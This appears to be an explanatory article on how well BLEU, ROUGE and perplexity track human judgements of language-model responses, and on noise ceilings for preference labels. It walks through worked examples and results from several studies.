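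ROUGE-N = matching n-grams / n-grams in the reference

ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appear in the same order in the response and the reference, even with other words in between. Recall (*R*) is the length of this series divided by the length of the reference, and precision (*P*) is its length divided by the length of the response. With equal weight on each, ROUGE-L is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

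### A wrong answer that outscores a right one

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a runny yolk. The reference is "Boil the egg for six minutes, then put it in cold water." Response A is "Cook the egg for six minutes and cool it under the tap." Response B is "Boil the egg for sixteen minutes, then put it in cold water." Response A is right, and response B produces a hard-boiled egg. All three texts have 12 words, so BLEU applies no brevity penalty.

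| | Response A (right) | Response B (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Matching single words | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Matching two-word sequences | 4 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Matching three-word sequences | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Matching four-word sequences | 2 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| BLEU | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.50 | 0.92 |

Response B, the wrong answer, scores higher on every measure. Changing "six" to "sixteen" ruins the advice but removes only one matching word and the phrases that contain it. Response A loses credit for "cook", "cool" and "tap", which are good word choices but don't appear in the reference.

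Adding a second reference narrows the gap, but response B still scores higher. If the second reference reads "Cook it for six minutes, then cool it under the tap", response A's BLEU score rises to 0.63, while response B's stays at 0.73. Extra references give credit to more correct answers, but they don't increase the penalty for a wrong number.

### From translation to conversation

BLEU is based on the assumption that a translation is better the closer it is to a professional's. Papineni and colleagues tested this with Chinese news stories that three commercial programs and two people had translated into English. BLEU ranked the five translators in the same order as native English speakers did when they rated the translations for readability. BLEU scores ranged from 0.05 for the weakest program to 0.26 for the better human translator. This was a fairly easy test, because even the weaker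 human translator scored twice as high as the best program.

BLEU's developers expected its scores to match human judgement when averaged over a whole set of texts, but warned that scores for single sentences would often differ from people's ratings. For example, a translation that says "East Asian economy" loses points if every reference says "economy of East Asia". The developers expected such errors to cancel out when comparing whole systems, but a preference label covers only one pair of responses, so there are no other scores to offset an error.

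Researchers later used both metrics on chatbots, where a good reply can differ from the reference in content as well as wording. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which someone suggests seeing a movie. The reference reply was "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active." A program's reply, "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!", made equally good sense but scored 0 on BLEU.

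The researchers tested the metrics on casual conversations from Twitter and technical-support conversations about the Ubuntu operating system. From each source, they took 20 conversations with five possible replies each. One reply was a random line from elsewhere, three came from programs, and a person wrote the fifth. Volunteers from a computer science department rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the researchers kept the ratings of 23 volunteers. Each conversation had a single reference reply.

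| Compared with the human ratings | Correlation, Twitter | Correlation, Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, single words only | 0.17 | −0.03 |
| BLEU, up to two-word sequences | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, up to four-word sequences | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| One half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The last row shows that inconsistent ratings can't explain the low correlations. Even the weak Twitter correlation came partly from words with little meaning. When the researchers removed common words and punctuation, the correlation for sequences of up to two words fell from 0.36 to 0.20. The estimates are rough because there were only 100 replies per source. The true correlation for Ubuntu, estimated at 0.12, could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.08 to 0.31, but even 0.31 would make BLEU a poor guide to which reply people liked.

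### BLEU against Chatbot Arena votes

Nine years later, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BLEUBERI*, found much better results. They started from a public set of Chatbot Arena votes, removed ties and very short or long texts, and sampled about 900 comparisons. The prompts had no reference answers, so nine language models wrote them. The researchers kept the 889 prompts that all nine models had answered, then checked how often the voter had chosen the response with the higher BLEU score.

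| Method | Agreement with voters |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model | 60.9% |
| Always choosing the longer response | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | Over 72% |
| BLEU, five references by different strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% or 75.6% |

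Chang and colleagues give two figures for the larger reward model, 75.6% in their introduction and 77.6% in their results section, and do not explain the difference. Their description of BLEU as matching strong reward models is fair if the larger model's rate was 75.6%, but less so if it was 77.6%, which is 3.4 points above BLEU. Each rate has a margin of error of about three points, so BLEU is probably, but not certainly, slightly worse. No method could reach 100%, because the voters are not fully consistent.

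The 65.1% is a better baseline than the 50% expected from guessing, because Arena's voters tend to choose longer responses. BLEU with five references beat the 65.1% baseline by nine percentage points, which is too large a difference to attribute to chance.

Some of BLEU's success probably still comes from length. Claude's references were on average 1.6 times as long as the responses, so the brevity penalty applied to many responses and favoured the longer of the two. Against a 320-word reference, a 200-word response keeps 55% of its score and a 160-word response keeps 37%. But neither the brevity penalty nor the n-gram precision on its own agreed with voters as well as the full formula did.

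ROUGE-L and BERTScore did about as well as BLEU when each used a single reference written by Claude. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words' meanings, so it can give credit for synonyms.

The researchers also compared different kinds of prompt, using 18,219 votes and one reference by Claude for each. BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, which the researchers suggest is because the same mathematical result can take many forms. BLEU gives no credit for an answer of 0.5 if the reference says 1/2, while a response with the wrong answer can share most of the reference's working.

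BLEU also seems to capture information that reward models miss. Chang and colleagues standardized the BLEU and reward-model scores, subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, then averaged them. The average agreed with voters more often than either score alone, which would not have happened if both had made the same mistakes.

### Why the result differs from 2016

Both studies used essentially the same formula but very different references. Liu and colleagues used whatever one person happened to reply in a conversation, while the Arena study used responses from models that developers had trained to answer requests well. Such a reference reflects choices about which facts matter, how much detail to give and how to lay out the answer. BLEU measures how closely each response follows those choices, so much of the judgement about quality is already in the reference.

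The effect of changing the reference model supports this explanation. With the same prompts, responses and formula, agreement rose from 60.9% with the weakest reference model to over 72% with the strongest. With the weakest reference model, BLEU did worse than choosing the longer response.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for the world's population in 2000, once in Ukrainian and once in English. Claude's reference had a heading for each language and gave a figure of about 6.1 billion. The response with similar headings and the right figure had a BLEU score of 0.18, and the other scored 0.10. The researchers picked this example from cases where BLEU agreed with the voter, so it shows how overlap can reflect accuracy and format, but not how often it does.

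The tasks also differed. A casual remark can have many good replies, while a request for a fact or a piece of code limits what a good response can contain. Liu and colleagues expected BLEU to work better on more constrained tasks. Longer responses also offer more phrases to match. In the 2016 study, only four Twitter and Ubuntu replies had a BLEU score noticeably above zero when the researchers included four-word sequences.

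The improvement is smaller than the two papers' conclusions suggest, because one reports correlations and the other reports agreement on pairs. The best Twitter correlation was 0.36. If scores and ratings roughly follow a normal distribution, this means the higher-scoring of two random replies would also be the better-rated one about 62% of the time. Measured this way, agreement rises from about 62% on Twitter, and little better than guessing on Ubuntu, to 74% on Arena. This comparison is still rough, because the Twitter replies came from different conversations, while both responses in each Arena pair answered the same prompt.

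A strong model can still write a poor reference. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable of the nine models, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the responses, and agreement was only 69.5%. Across the reference models, a larger difference in length went with lower agreement (correlation of −0.78). Chang and colleagues suspect that the many unmatched phrases in long texts obscure the useful ones. Another possible explanation is BLEU's brevity penalty. When the reference is 4.5 times as long as a response, making the response 10% longer raises its score by about 50% even if the share of matching phrases stays the same, so BLEU mostly favors the longer response.

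The Arena test also favoured BLEU because both responses in a pair were usually much worse than the reference, and the better one probably had more in common with it. The responses came from models available in 2023, while most of the strong references came from models released around 2025. The study does not show how well BLEU can rank two responses that are about as good as the reference.

### Training a model to raise its BLEU score

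If BLEU agrees with people almost as often as a reward model does, a developer could try training with BLEU instead. Chang and colleagues did this with three small models. For each prompt, the model wrote eight responses, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. One version of the training used BLEU scores, and another used scores from the smaller reward model.

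They trained on the 5,000 prompts, from a pool of 50,000, for which the untrained model's responses had the lowest BLEU scores. People had written 45% of the pool's references, and language models had written the rest. For comparison, the researchers trained each model to imitate the references directly, first for one pass through the data and then for 1,250 steps, the same number as in the BLEU training. The table shows average scores from an LLM judge on four benchmarks.

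| Starting model | Before training | Imitation, one pass | Imitation, 1,250 steps | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

Training with BLEU scores came within about one point of training with the reward model for two of the three models and was 2.4 points behind for the other. The training procedure alone did not produce the gains, because random scores left the larger Qwen model almost unchanged and made the smaller one worse. But training the models to imitate the references for the same number of steps worked better than BLEU for both Qwen models and equally well for Llama, so most of the gains may come from the references.

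The choice of reference mattered here too. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 prompts, training the larger Qwen model on the original references raised its average to 45.3. Training it on Gemini's long references left it at 34.6, about where it started.

A model can learn to exploit a simple score, so the researchers also had two people compare 120 pairs of responses from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5 7B. One annotator rated the BLEU-trained model's response at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. The researchers conclude that the two models were equally good, but these rates count every tie in BLEU's favour. The second annotator preferred the reward-model version in the other 47.5% of pairs. If they called more than 5% of pairs a tie, they preferred the reward-model version more often than the BLEU version. Both annotators were among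 the paper's authors, although they had not helped to set up the task.

An automatic fact-checker scored the BLEU-trained model higher on factual accuracy than the reward-model version on two of three sets of questions and about the same on the third. This makes sense if the references were mostly accurate, because repeating their true statements raises a response's overlap with them. A reward model has no reference to compare a claim with and may give a high score to a false claim that sounds right.

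BLEU can score a response up to 48 times as fast as the smaller reward model, but it first needs reference answers. The researchers paid about $350 in total to have Claude, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini each answer all 50,000 prompts. Most of that went to Claude, and Gemini was free at the time. Collecting human preferences on that scale would cost far more.

### Where overlap with a reference fails

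Both metrics need a reference, and many real uses of language models have none. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 48 existing metrics on five tasks, including travel planning and code completion. Four of the tasks had no references, so only 19 of the metrics could run on them. On those four tasks, the best existing metric had a Kendall correlation of 0.07 to 0.33 with human feedback. Ignoring ties, 0.33 means that the metric's order matched people's order for about two thirds of pairs.

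A language model can write the missing references, but a single reference can't represent all the good responses to an open-ended prompt. Two excellent poems about autumn may share few words. Even so, BLEU came close to the reward models on Arena's writing prompts, although that category included summarising and editing, where the prompt largely determines the content. Training on BLEU didn't seem to hurt creativity either, as the larger Qwen model scored 66.7 on a benchmark's creative tasks after BLEU training and 67.2 after training with the reward model. The clearest failures are still in casual conversation.

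The 74.2% figure should not be used as evidence about safety, because Chang and colleagues dropped every prompt that any reference model had declined to answer. That removed many of the cases where the main question is whether to help at all. Overlap is likely to be a poor guide in those cases. If the reference is a refusal, any other refusal will share stock phrases with it, whether or not it explains the reason or offers safer help. A response that reverses a warning can also score highly. Removing "not" from "Do not take these tablets with alcohol" leaves six of the seven words, for a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.86.

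A response that is better than the reference also loses points. An exact copy of the reference gets full marks, so a response that corrects a mistake in the reference will usually score lower than one that repeats it. This hardly mattered when BLEU's designers compared crude translation programs with professional translators, but it matters much more for today's leading models because no clearly better model exists to write the references. References written by one company's model could also bias a ranking towards other models that write in a similar style.

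### Scores for deliberately damaged answers

A newer study, *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026), tested whether metrics' scores fall as answers get worse, as a good metric's should. Language models rewrote reference answers at six levels of damage, from a paraphrase that kept the meaning (level 0) to a version that contradicted the original (level 5). The study also measured how well each metric correlated with human judgements of real outputs.

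They summarise BLEU as having low or negative correlations with both human judgements and damage levels, but in their tables all of its correlations with human judgements are positive, ranging from 0.15 to 0.53. The negative correlations, as low as about −0.3, are only with damage levels, and only in one dataset of questions about the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Ukraine.

A negative value means that BLEU tended to give higher scores to more heavily damaged answers. The likely reason is the same as in the egg example. The instructions for level 0 asked for different words with the same meaning, while a model can contradict a short answer by changing only a name or number. This made the test especially hard for BLEU, but a metric that scores a faithful paraphrase below a false statement is still flawed.

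The next table shows correlations with human judgements for some of the datasets. The ranges cover different settings of each metric. The last column is for chrF, which compares sequences of characters instead of whole words, so "boil" and "boiling" partly match.

| Task | BLEU | ROUGE-L | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about the Czech Republic, in English | 0.45–0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62–0.63 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.28–0.36 | 0.54 | 0.53–0.54 |
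| News summaries | 0.47–0.53 | 0.56 | About 0.70 |
| English to Czech translation | 0.23–0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| English to Icelandic translation | 0.34–0.37 | 0.35 | 0.32–0.34 |

BLEU was clearly the weakest of the three on questions, but not on translation, the task it was designed for. All three did worse on translation than COMET, a model trained on human ratings of translations. The best version of COMET reached 0.39 for Czech and 0.47 for Icelandic. The values for Czech may be low partly because, as Eigler and colleagues point out, translations into Czech were consistently strong, which makes them hard to rank.

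A metric's software can also lower its correlation with human judgements. The standard ROUGE program discards most Cyrillic characters, so it had little text to compare when scoring answers in Ukrainian. The correlation for ROUGE-1 was 0.14 on those answers and 0.46 on their English translations.

### How researchers use these metrics now

BLEU and ROUGE remain common despite decades of criticism. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation, published at four major conferences from 2020 to 2025. About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics. BLEU appeared in 81.5% of machine translation papers and was the most frequent automatic metric in dialogue papers, even though Liu and colleagues had advised against using it for dialogue.

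The main change has been the arrival of LLM judges, which fewer than 1% of papers used before 2023 and 46% used in 2025. Over the whole period, the share of papers with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. Researchers have mostly added new methods without dropping the old ones, a habit that Yang and colleagues call "metric inertia". They think it persists partly because older datasets come with one reference per item, which makes overlap easy to compute.

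Counting papers does not show how much weight researchers gave each score, because a paper may report BLEU only so that readers can compare its results with earlier work. Papers also rarely explain what the scores are supposed to measure. In a hand-checked sample of 50 papers, only 12% of the mentions of BLEU and 11% of the mentions of ROUGE named a specific quality. The named qualities varied, with BLEU standing for coherence in one paper and relevance in another.

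Yang and colleagues recommend treating overlap scores as secondary for open-ended tasks and adding metrics that compare meaning, such as BERTScore. These metrics should handle paraphrases better, but they may not match human preference much more closely. On the Arena votes, BERTScore and BLEU agreed with people about equally often when both used Claude's references. The choice of reference model affected agreement much more than the choice between these two metrics.

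## What does perplexity say about the quality of a response?

Unlike BLEU and ROUGE, perplexity doesn't require a reference answer. It measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, which makes it a fairly good guide to whether a response is fluent, but a poor guide to whether it is helpful, true or safe.

### The formula

A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity combines the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next. For *N* tokens with probabilities *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, *zip2zip* (2025), a paper on tokenisation, gives the standard formula:

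perplexity = (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

Suppose "The cat sat down" is four tokens long, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 256^(1/4) = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing between four equally likely tokens. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which means the model predicted every token with certainty. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, which is the average of −ln *q* over the tokens, where *q* is the probability the model gave each token (1.39 in this example).

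One unlikely token raises perplexity much more in a short text than in a long one. If "down" had a probability of 1/1,000 instead of 1/4, the perplexity would rise from 4 to about 16. The same change to one token in a 400-token text would raise perplexity from 4 to only 4.06.

### Held-out text and responses

Researchers use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. One is held-out perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it neither wrote nor saw in training. A low score means the model fits that kind of text well, but the measurement doesn't involve the model's own responses.

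Response perplexity measures how predictable a response is to a scoring model, which is often not the model that wrote it. The score depends on whether the scoring model's input includes the prompt. For example, the answer "Canberra" is hard to predict on its own but easy to predict after a question about Australia's capital.

Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, explain why a low score means different things in the two cases. Log-perplexity has two parts:

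held-out log-perplexity = variety of the held-out text + mismatch between that text and the model

response log-perplexity = variety of the model's responses + mismatch between those responses and the scoring model

Here "variety" is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a source of text is, and both parts are averages per token. Every model is tested on the same held-out text, so the text's variety is constant and a lower score always means a better fit. But the variety of responses depends on the model that writes them, so response perplexity can fall because the responses became more realistic or more alike. A model gets the best possible score by always writing the one text to which the scoring model assigns the highest probability, whatever the text is about.

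### Why different tokenisers give different scores

A tokeniser splits text into tokens, and models from different developers usually use different ones. Suppose one model treats "unbelievable" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/64. Another splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, so the whole word also has a probability of 1/64. The two models predict the word equally well, but their per-token perplexities are 64 and 4.

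A common remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every model. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × log-perplexity / ln 2

"Unbelievable" takes up 12 bytes, so both models score 0.5 bits per byte. However, *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) cites a warning from the developers of Paloma, an earlier benchmark, that dividing by bytes only partly corrects for different vocabularies and that it is better to compare models with the same vocabulary.

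This problem mostly affects held-out perplexity. If one model scores all the responses, it splits them all into tokens the same way. But response perplexities from studies that use different scoring models are not comparable.

### Where perplexity matches human ratings

Perplexity can be a good guide to fluency when averaged over many texts. In *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning*, Fried, Ou and Krojer (2023) studied captions meant to help a reader pick one picture out of ten similar ones. They measured the captions' perplexity with GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. For 100 sets of pictures, they also had three crowdworkers per caption try to find the right picture and rate the caption's fluency from 1 to 5.

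PICL is the researchers' own method, and E-S and Incre-RSA are earlier ones. The researchers ran the earlier methods with two settings. One made the captions as informative as possible to another AI model, and the other brought the captions' perplexity close to PICL's.

| Source of captions | Mean perplexity | Human fluency rating | Readers who found the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captioning model | 99 | 4.80 | 48.7% |
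| People | 138 | 4.76 | 81.7% |
| E-S, perplexity matched to PICL | 367 | 4.54 | 63.7% |
| PICL | 380 | 4.07 | 65.7% |
| Incre-RSA, perplexity matched to PICL | 447 | 4.23 | 53.3% |
| Incre-RSA, most informative | 2,703 | 2.87 | 50.7% |
| E-S, most informative | 4,094 | 3.59 | 54.0% |

Perplexity and the fluency ratings put 19 of the 21 pairs of sources in the same order. Fried and colleagues conclude that GPT-2's perplexity is a good proxy for human judgements of fluency. The test was fairly easy, because the highest perplexity was about 40 times the lowest. The three sources with perplexities between 367 and 447 had fluency ratings from 4.07 to 4.54, and perplexity did not rank these three in the same order as the ratings. The study also compared averages, so it does not show how well perplexity predicts which of two captions a reader would find more fluent.

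Fluency had little to do with usefulness, as the last column shows. The ordinary captioning model had the lowest perplexity and the highest fluency rating, but its captions were the least helpful for finding the picture. It wrote captions such as "A bookshelf full of books in a library", which would fit several of the ten pictures. A detail that sets one picture apart is usually less predictable, so a useful caption can have a higher perplexity.

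### Better responses from a model with worse perplexity

A model's responses may still be improving when its held-out perplexity starts to rise during training, although developers usually take that rise as a sign of overfitting, where the model memorises its examples instead of learning general patterns. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and responses. As training continued, the model's responses improved even though its perplexity rose on 2,000 held-out examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

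The researchers first noticed this by reading responses, then measured it by having ChatGPT grade the responses for helpfulness. The published trend therefore relies on an early LLM judge, not on human labels. Because perplexity didn't help them decide when to stop training, they chose the final version of the model by hand, using 50 test prompts.

*The Hyperfitting Phenomenon* (2024) later found a similar effect with human raters. The researchers deliberately overfitted models to a very small set of texts. In a study with over 20,000 annotations, people rated the overfitted models' open-ended writing higher than the original models'.

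Overconfidence probably explains much of this. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) repeated the experiment and found that held-out perplexity rose steeply, while the share of tokens on which the model's top prediction was wrong stayed fairly stable. The model had come to assign much more probability to its top prediction and very little to other words that a person might reasonably have written. This raises perplexity on other people's text but does not stop the model from writing well.

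*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) offers a related explanation for why multiple-choice scores can keep improving after held-out perplexity starts to rise. These scores depend only on whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, and the gap between right and wrong answers kept growing in overfitted models.

### A list of common words that scored well

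Franca and Tong tested response perplexity on diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. Calculating these models' exact held-out perplexity is usually impractical, so researchers use GPT-2 to compute the perplexity of texts the models generate without a prompt. They call this generative perplexity.

To show that this score is easy to exploit, Franca and Tong built four untrained text generators. One, Periodic-400, lists the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web pages in order of frequency, then repeats the list until it reaches 1,024 tokens. Every text it produces is the same and begins ", the. to of and a in". Franca and Tong compared the four generators with 12 trained models, using 1,024 texts from each.

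Periodic-400, which repeats a list of words, had a perplexity of 19.6, the second lowest of the 16 generators. This is probably because GPT-2 can predict the later repetitions after reading the list once. If it predicted them perfectly, the first pass could have a perplexity of about 2,000 and the whole text would still score 19.6. Measuring the variety of words within each text is a common safeguard, but it did not help here because Periodic-400 had the most varied vocabulary of all.

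The researchers then had four LLM judges compare full texts in pairs, showing each pair in both orders, and converted the results to Elo ratings. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra ranked Periodic-400 last. Two other judges also placed all four untrained generators below every trained model. The fourth, MiniMax-M3, declared a tie in 93% of comparisons, so its ranking means little.

The table shows some of the results. The two sets of ratings are on different scales, so only the order within each column is meaningful.

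| Source of text | Perplexity | Nemotron's rating | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real web pages | 17.1 | 2,553 | 1,555 |
| CoBit-M | 19.3 | 1,691 | 1,459 |
| Periodic-400 | 19.6 | 679 | Not tested |
| Plaid | 20.7 | 2,026 | 1,594 |
| ELF-M | 22.0 | 1,817 | 1,628 |
| SEDD | 110.0 | 1,477 | 1,349 |

Nine people compared the first 35 words of texts from the 12 trained models and real web pages, choosing the more fluent and coherent text or skipping the pair. The researchers kept 300 comparisons. They left out the untrained generators because the output was obviously incoherent, so the human check does not directly test Periodic-400's last place. This matters little because Periodic-400's output is a list of words, but the check is also weak evidence about the trained models. Each source appeared in only 41 to 49 comparisons, and people rated two models above real web pages, perhaps because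 35 words are too few to show a text becoming incoherent.

Perplexity's rank correlation with Nemotron's ratings rose from 0.46 to 0.90 when the untrained generators were excluded. Based on the published figures, its correlation with the human ratings was then 0.66, almost the same as Nemotron's 0.67. Perplexity therefore predicted which ordinary texts people would find fluent about as well as a large LLM judge did, although both correlations are imprecise because the sample had only 12 models. Perplexity and the human ratings disagreed most about CoBit-M, which had the lowest perplexity of the 12 but came ninth in the human ranking.

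LLM judges can also favour predictable text, so the close match with Nemotron is not independent evidence of quality. *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025) found that models checking mathematical solutions were more likely to call a solution wrong when its wording was less predictable to them. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a judge gave texts that were less predictable to it lower scores on all 11 subjective qualities, including originality and novelty.

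Human experts do not always share this tendency. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) covers 8,005 conference papers and reports that reviewers gave slightly higher ratings to those with higher perplexity, though the relationship was very weak.

### Does the least surprising response tend to be safer?

In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) tested whether choosing responses by perplexity makes them safer. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's choice of words that lets a program recognise the text later. They found that adding one made some models comply with more harmful requests and others refuse more harmless ones.

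To counter watermarking's effects on model behavior, researchers generated several watermarked responses to each prompt and kept the one with the lowest perplexity. This did not consistently reduce unsafe responses, make answers more truthful or reduce unnecessary refusals. Some models still gave more unsafe responses than they had without a watermark, while others became safer but refused more harmless requests.

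Choosing with a reward model worked much better than choosing by perplexity. Two to four candidates were usually enough to restore the original behaviour. The average reward also kept rising with more candidates, whereas choosing by perplexity soon stopped helping. The reward comparison favours the reward model by design, but separate LLM judges assessed safety and truthfulness. The study covered only watermarked responses, so the result might differ for ordinary ones. The explanation, that a clear refusal and a clear set of dangerous instructions can be equally fluent, should apply to both.

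### A proof that low perplexity can hide a mistake

Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved that some failures of perplexity are unavoidable for a wide class of models. The proof concerns a model's perplexity on the correct answer, not the perplexity of a response under a separate scoring model. The task is to copy a string of 0s and 1s, and the argument goes as follows:

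1. Suppose a model can copy some string correctly however long it gets, with at least 99% confidence in every digit. The string could be all 0s.
2. Take a very long version of the string and change one digit to a 1. An earlier theorem shows that the model's predictions barely change if two inputs have the same length and final symbol and differ in a small enough share of positions.
3. The model therefore still predicts a 0 at every position and copies the changed string wrongly.
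4. Its perplexity on the correct copy stays low anyway, because the one badly predicted digit is averaged with all the others.

With 1,000 digits, the perplexity is 1.010 for the original string. If the model gives the changed digit a probability of 1%, the perplexity for the changed string is 1.015. As the string gets longer, the difference shrinks towards zero.

The proof assumes a decoder-only Transformer, the design behind most chatbots, whose method of encoding word positions meets a condition that most common methods satisfy. The model must always output its most probable token, and its probabilities must stay above zero. The result holds only for long enough strings. With random sampling, the model will probably still fail to copy a long enough changed string. If random slips are unlikely, it will most likely write the original string instead, and if they are likely, it can't copy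 either string reliably.

Veličković and colleagues saw the same pattern in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, when they asked it to copy strings of 0s with and without a 1 at the end. The results were noisy because the model sometimes tried to stop early. The proof shows that such mistakes must exist, but it doesn't show that they are common in ordinary responses. The averaging in step 4 does apply to any long text, however, so one wrong dose in a page of medical advice would barely affect the page's perplexity.

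### When the less accurate model has the lower perplexity

Averaging is not the only problem. Perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy, so it can favour a less accurate model even when each answer is a single token. To show this, Veličković and colleagues considered questions with two possible answers and a model that is equally confident every time. If *a* is its accuracy and *c* is its confidence in the answer it chooses:

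log-perplexity = −*a* ln *c* − (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *c*)

The table applies the formula to four imaginary models.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 1.84 |
| B | 80% | 99% | 2.53 |
| C | 90% | 60% | 1.74 |
| D | 80% | 80% | 1.65 |

A developer choosing between A and B by perplexity would pick A, although B is right more often. When B is wrong, it gives the correct answer a probability of only 1%, which raises its perplexity more than its extra correct answers lower it. At 99% confidence, B would need an accuracy of about 87% to match A's perplexity. D also has a lower perplexity than C, the most accurate of the four, because C is underconfident when it is right.

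Real models are not equally confident about every answer, so the researchers also trained a small Transformer to determine whether a string contained an odd or even number of 1s, and saved it every 100 training steps. On new strings of up to 16 digits, the lengths it had trained on, saved versions with lower perplexity tended to be more accurate (correlation of −0.94 between log-perplexity and accuracy). On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the highest perplexities. Choosing a model by perplexity is therefore riskiest when the model will be used on tasks unlike its training data.

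### What can perplexity add to preference labels?

Perplexity is most useful for finding broken text before anyone labels it. The garbled captions had average perplexities in the thousands, compared with about 100 to 140 for captions that read naturally. An unusually low score can also indicate a problem, because repetitive text is easy to predict. Some versions of Franca and Tong's repeating list scored between 4.7 and 7.1, compared with 17.1 for real web pages.

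Any perplexity cut-off has to be based on ordinary texts of the same kind and length, because human captions and web pages had very different perplexities under versions of GPT-2. Even then, some broken text will pass. For example, Periodic-400's score of 19.6 looks normal, although a simple count of repeated phrases would detect the problem.

Perplexity cannot replace human preference labels, because a response can be easy to predict for reasons unrelated to its quality. A popular myth may be more predictable than its correction if it appeared more often in the scoring model's training data. A polite reply that ignores the user's question can be fluent, as can instructions for hurting someone. Annotators also tend to reward fluent, confident writing, so low perplexity may only reflect the style that leads them to overlook errors.

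## Can automatic metrics and human labels check each other?

Researchers judge automatic metrics by how well they match human labels, but the labels contain mistakes too. When a metric and a label disagree, either could be wrong, so the item may need a second look. Agreement doesn't prove that either is right, because both could be wrong. It also helps to know how closely even a perfect metric could match labels that contain mistakes.

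### The noise ceiling for preference labels

The noise ceiling is the highest agreement with human labels that any metric could reach, given how inconsistent the labels are. Suppose every pair of responses has a stable consensus choice, and each annotator independently makes that choice with probability *p*. Two annotators agree if both make the consensus choice or both miss it:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

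If two annotators agree 65% of the time, the chance *p* that either one makes the consensus choice is about 0.77. A metric that always made the consensus choice would therefore match a single person's label only about 77% of the time.

A perfect metric matches people more often than they match each other because only one side of the comparison is noisy. A majority label is less noisy than a single label, so the ceiling against it is higher still. With the same annotators, the expected rates are:

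| Comparison | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| One person and another person | 65% |
| One person and the majority of three others | 70% |
| A perfect metric and one person | 77% |
| A perfect metric and the majority of three people | 87% |

Real judges show the same pattern. In *ReFigBench* (2026), a test of how well models rebuild scientific figures in PowerPoint, an automated judge matched 72.4% of individual preferences, more often than two annotators matched each other. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 images. A judge's kappa with each person was 0.53 to 0.58, close to the average of 0.53 between pairs of people, but its kappa with the majority label was 0.73. The judge's scores were the same in both comparisons, so the higher kappa came from using the majority label as the human standard.

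BLEU's 74.2% agreement with Chatbot Arena votes is hard to interpret without knowing the highest agreement a metric could reach, which depends on how often voters agree with each other. If two voters would agree 65% of the time, that ceiling is about 77%, and BLEU is three points below it. If they would agree 81% of the time, as MT-Bench's annotators did when ties were excluded, the ceiling is 89% and BLEU is 15 points below it. Arena normally collects only one vote per conversation, so we can't tell from its votes which agreement rate is closer to the true one.

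### What breaks the simple model

The formula assumes that *p* is the same for every pair, which is unlikely. Suppose instead that everyone agrees on 30% of pairs and people split evenly on the other 70%. Two annotators still agree 65% of the time, but a metric that doesn't adapt to each person can now match at most 65% of labels, because either choice on an evenly split pair matches only half of the people. For such a metric, an agreement rate of 65% is therefore compatible with a ceiling from 65% to 77%.

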